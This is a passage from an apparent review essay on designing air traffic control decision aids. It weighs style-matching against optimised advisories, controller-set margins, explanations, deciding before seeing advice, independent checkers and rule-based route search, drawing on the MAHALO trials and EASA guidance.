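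Westin did not test the proposal. The closest evidence is that people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments estimated better after working with an accurate algorithm. That algorithm was accurate from the start, so the result supports the learning part of the proposal but not the matching phase. Westin also suggests using the approach during training, but he thinks novices lack a settled style and may care less whether an aid matches it, so experienced controllers with a new tool seem a better audience.

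The main danger is that people who come to trust an aid because it agrees with them will also trust its later advice. Lu and Yin's participants relied more on a model that had agreed with them, even when it was wrong. If the aid's target were mistaken, as the 10.5 nm target in Sweden may have been, controllers would adopt it with little scrutiny.

### Should the controller know about the shift?

Small steps are hard to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aid's advice moves by 0.25 nm while the controller's own margins vary with a standard deviation of 2 nm. A statistician would need about 500 conflicts to reliably distinguish the new advice from the controller's unaided solutions, and a controller working from memory would almost certainly miss the difference. An aid could therefore change how people work without their knowledge.

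Westin asks whether it is ethical to build automation that influences a person's behaviour, even when the automation's behaviour matches that person's. He also raises privacy, since the aid needs a record of how each person works, and suggests borrowing from ethical guidelines on persuasive technology. He does not specifically discuss steering people without telling them.

The argument for not telling people that the advice follows their own style is that disclosure might spoil the benefit. Westin wonders whether disclosure would strengthen or cancel it, and no trial has shown which.

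But controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and they can't judge advice well if they don't know its purpose. Secrecy is also bad for safety because it hides faults. Controllers can notice a fault in a familiar aid when it behaves strangely, but if its proposals drift on purpose and without notice, a drift caused by bad data or a faulty update will look the same. It would be better to tell controllers that the aid will move toward shorter detours, show them the margin it is aiming for, and let them stop the shift. If acceptance then collapses, it depended on controllers not knowing about the shift.

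### Let the controller set the margin

For future research, Westin and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the system optimises the solution and controllers tune certain parameters. In MAHALO, the separation margin looked like the most promising parameter to tune, and the project's guidelines also recommend it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) set out the twenty guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*.

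Controllers in MAHALO tended to respond better when their usual margins were close to the optimised one, but the margin did not explain all the Swedish results. Nobody has let controllers set the margin themselves. Cocchioni and colleagues also note that only some controllers care which aircraft is moved.

The form of the setting matters too. With w as the weight on separation, the route-finding program by Zou and colleagues looks for the path with the lowest

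cost = (1 − w) × delay / 300 seconds + w × 5 nm / separation

The crossing example with a turn 40 nm out at 450 knots shows how different weights would affect the result if the program could adjust only the size of the turn. The figures don't include the slight loss of margin when the aircraft turns back.

| Weight on separation | Margin chosen | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | about 7 nm | 2.2 nm |
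| 0.29 | about 10 nm | 4.2 nm |
| 0.50 | about 14 nm | 7.6 nm |

A controller who left the control in the middle, thinking that was neutral, would get nearly three times the required separation. A setting in nautical miles, with the extra distance shown beside it, would be much clearer.

Controllers may set the aid to match their old habit. In this example, choosing 10 nm instead of 7 nm adds about 2 nm of flying each time. But the aid can still choose a better aircraft to turn or a better time to turn it, and the extra distance is now visible. The organisation that runs the airspace could also limit the range of settings controllers can choose.

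MAHALO's controllers already had a version of this freedom because they could adjust each proposed heading. Cocchioni and colleagues believe the benefit of this flexibility outweighs the "(slight) performance decrements" that occur when a controller turns an optimal advisory into a suboptimal one, since controllers bear the final responsibility. MAHALO did not measure the size of those losses.

### Match by default, and give a reason for departing

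Westin accepts that an aid should never propose an unsafe solution just because it matches the controller's style. When that style is unsuitable, he wants the aid to propose something else and explain why. He thinks a matching aid could do this because it must already model the controller's style and the situation, so it could evaluate the controller's usual solution.

That doesn't follow for a model that only imitates, as MAHALO's personal models did. The aid needs a separate way to evaluate solutions.

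Controllers may not accept safety-related departures from their own style. In MUFASA, they rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, and they might reject these departures as often. The colleagues' solutions came without reasons, so giving reasons for the departures might improve acceptance.

MAHALO's explanations did not reliably help, and could reveal disagreement that did not show when controllers saw only a heading line. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, the half of controllers whose usual margins were farther from the optimised one agreed with the advisory more than the closer half when they saw only the line (p = .031). With the fullest explanation, the closer half agreed more, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .094). The closer half also said they understood the fully explained advisory better (p = .031), although everyone had the same text. Ratings of understanding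 may therefore partly measure agreement.

MAHALO's text gave the margin the advisory aimed for but didn't explain why it was better than the controller's own. Westin and colleagues name giving such reasons as the next step. A controller can check a reason like "Your usual turn passes 3 nm from a climbing aircraft" on the radar screen, whereas with only a target of 6.6 nm, the controller can mostly just compare it with their usual margin.

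Lower acceptance after an explanation can also be a good result. CORDIS describes a thought experiment in which an aid works badly, so a clear explanation should make controllers accept less of its advice. A trial would have to include advisories known to be bad to find out whether explanations help people tell good departures from bad ones.

Cocchioni and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion, that MAHALO points to the greatest benefits from highly personalised advice with little explanation, because transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. In practice, "the right thing" here means what the controller prefers, so an unsafe proposal in a familiar style would come with the least information for checking it. More sensibly, they also recommend more explanation where the aid and the controller work differently.

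Controllers would stop reading an aid's reasons if its suggestions departed from their own style too often. The aid could interrupt only for safety and save small improvements in fuel or distance for a review after the shift, when controllers have time to study an unfamiliar solution.

### Let the controller decide first

Outside aviation, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared simple explanations of an AI's recommendations with "cognitive forcing functions", features that push users to reason for themselves, for example by having them think before they see the advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did.

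*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three designs, in which the person decides before seeing the recommendation, waits for it, or chooses whether and when to see it. Deciding first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls later judgement toward it. The pilots in Layton's study seem to have been affected in a similar way when the program's route led them back between two thunderstorms.

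Users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they like demanding thought, benefited more than others. Controllers, who have rejected unwelcome software before, might well resent an extra step.

Deciding first also uses up the time the aid was supposed to save. Suppose, with invented figures, that solving a conflict takes 20 seconds and judging an advisory takes 5. If the advice comes first and the controller accepts 75% of it, the average is 10 seconds per conflict, because the controller solves only the conflicts for which they reject the advice. If the controller always decides first, the average is 25 seconds. MAHALO's guidelines instead recommend that aids give their advice before the operator has decided how to act.

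A critique takes less time. The controller enters a planned turn, and the aid responds only if it finds a fault. Safe plans in any style go through, so the controller usually has no advice to accept or reject. However, the aid doesn't help find a solution, and it lets safe but wasteful plans pass unless its developers also make it comment on distance.

Deciding first is also a weak defence against slow changes in habit. Participants in the face task answered before they saw the network's answer, and their answers still drifted toward its bias. In Yaniv's experiments, people who had already given an estimate discounted useful advice, so this design seems better at protecting people from bad advice than at getting them to use good advice.

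Its main practical advantage is that it records what controllers would have done unaided. A small sample of conflicts, perhaps in quiet traffic, would be enough.

### Keep a checker that never learned from the controller

A separate checker takes a planned turn, from the controller or from the aid, and calculates the path that would result. It is not trained on the controller's decisions, so it does not learn the controller's mistakes from them. Mallard's simulator checks Mallard's own plans in this way. A checker could be added to any of the other designs, including one that closely matches its user.

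No trial has measured how many mistakes such a checker would catch in a control room. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives developers a reason to consider one. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, it says that AI-based tools may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that they are fit for purpose, if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". The passage concerns tools that approved organisations use, so it may not cover advisories on a controller's screen. Even if it does, a controller's quick glance at a familiar proposal would hardly count as full verification.

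The rate of false alarms will probably decide whether controllers keep paying attention to the checker's alarms. Suppose that 2% of plans are unsafe and the checker catches 95% of those. In 1,000 conflicts, it raises 19 justified alarms. If it also flags 1% of the safe plans, about two in three of its alarms are justified, but if it flags 8% of them, only about one in five is.

The second rate is plausible. Zou and colleagues compared three ways of detecting conflicts in the same program. The program found a conflict-free path for 99.67% of aircraft using the distance between aircraft, 98.52% using a map of the zones where a conflict could occur, and 91.58% using a record of when each square of a grid is occupied. The grid method had the lowest rate because it is the most cautious, so a checker that used it would probably object to some good plans from a planner that used distances.

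All three methods also assume, as the program does, that forecasts are perfect, so none would catch a pilot who turned late. Knight and Leveson found that programs built by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, and a checker that bases its forecast on the aid's data inherits any fault in that data.

### Search within controllers' rules

A checker can reject a bad plan but can't supply a better one. The method in the July 2026 paper by Zou and colleagues searches for short paths while following rules that controllers would recognise.

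The program covers the sector with a grid of points 5 nm apart and searches it using A*, a standard route-finding method. From the aircraft's position, it finds the points the aircraft could reach with a turn of at most 60 degrees, a leg of at least 10 nm, and a total delay of at most 300 seconds. Zou and colleagues chose the minimum leg length after discussions with controllers. The program discards points whose legs would come within 5 nm of another aircraft. It then continues from the point with the lowest sum of time already flown and shortest possible time remaining, and repeats these steps until it reaches the exit.

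The tests covered 2 to 20 aircraft, with 100 random scenarios for each number. All the aircraft entered the sector at once and at the same level, which is harder than normal traffic. With 20 aircraft, the direct routes could cross around 100 times. The average delay was generally below 45 seconds. The fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds per path, so a controller could try out a plan and see the result at once.

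The paths are only close to the best because the program treats the earliest arrival at a point as the best one. A later arrival can be better, since a leg that other traffic blocks at 13:00 may be open at 13:10. A slower version that also records the direction from which the aircraft reached each point generally found paths slightly more often, but it has the same weakness. A finer grid finds more paths but takes longer.

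Zou and colleagues claim that controllers will find the program's solutions easier to understand and accept, but no controllers took part, so this remains untested. They also did not compare the program with existing algorithms, which they considered unsuitable for the problem.

Following controllers' shared rules may not be enough to win their acceptance. Controllers in MUFASA often rejected solutions from colleagues who presumably knew the same rules. MAHALO's guidelines also report no added benefit from advice based on a whole group's preferences. Rules can exclude bizarre paths without making a solution feel like the controller's own. They may also exclude the best path, since the 10 nm minimum leg rules out some solutions by design.

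Some displays show every safe option and recommend none, such as the one the Maastricht control centre introduced in 2024. They avoid the problem of getting people to accept advice, but Zou and colleagues say they often fail to lead to optimal solutions.

### What the guidelines say

In MAHALO's guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues say that matching "should not be the main objective". They recommend that future systems optimise, adjust the solution to the individual's preferences "when feasible and appropriate", and explain any departure. Westin's rule instead makes the controller's style the default and requires a reason to depart from it. The two approaches give different advice mainly when the best solution is only slightly better than the one that matches the controller's style.

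MAHALO's guidelines also warn that a model that mimics one person could make the whole system perform worse, and recommend testing personalised aids against performance targets, even when the controller is consistent. This is their most useful recommendation, because MAHALO's own trials lacked such a test. Other guidelines are worded more firmly than the results justify. One says that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, although the Italian controllers in one scenario preferred optimised advice. The guidelines also suggest that machine-learning optimisation suits planning across several sectors better than resolving last-minute conflicts. Habits would be less of an obstacle to accepting better solutions at the planning stage.

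European regulators are still writing their rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its guidance paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the kind of method behind MAHALO's optimised model, and to advanced automation that may run without a person present.

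EASA's September paper takes no position on whether advice should match its user, but several of its principles are relevant to that choice. It distinguishes AI that supports people's decisions (Level 1) from AI that acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2). An advisory that waits for the controller would probably be Level 1, while one that the system carries out when the time runs out, as under one of MUFASA's rules, looks more like Level 2.

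EASA also wants the evidence for a system to be in proportion to its safety risk and to how much people rely on it. Matching is meant to make controllers rely on an aid more readily, so a matching aid should need more evidence. EASA also asks for representative training data, but MAHALO's personal models were based on six examples per conflict, which are unlikely to be representative. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

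| Design | Acceptance | Better solutions | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match first, then shift | Probably high at first, unknown after the shift | Only if habits follow and the target is right | Weak while the aid matches |
| Optimise, with a margin the controller sets | Probably higher when the margin is the objection | Yes, apart from the margin | Fair, as the aid doesn't copy the user's choice of aircraft or timing |
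| Match, and depart with a reason | High for matches, uncertain for departures | Only where the aid can recognise one | None without a separate way to evaluate plans |
| Controller decides first | Poor user ratings outside aviation, and less reliance on wrong advice | Limited, because people discount advice after deciding | Good for each decision, weaker against slow drift |
| Separate checker | Depends on the rate of false alarms | No, it only removes unsafe plans | Strongest, except where forecasts are shared |
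| Search within controllers' rules | Untested | Short delays in simulation, if aircraft fly as predicted | Fair, as the program doesn't learn from the user |
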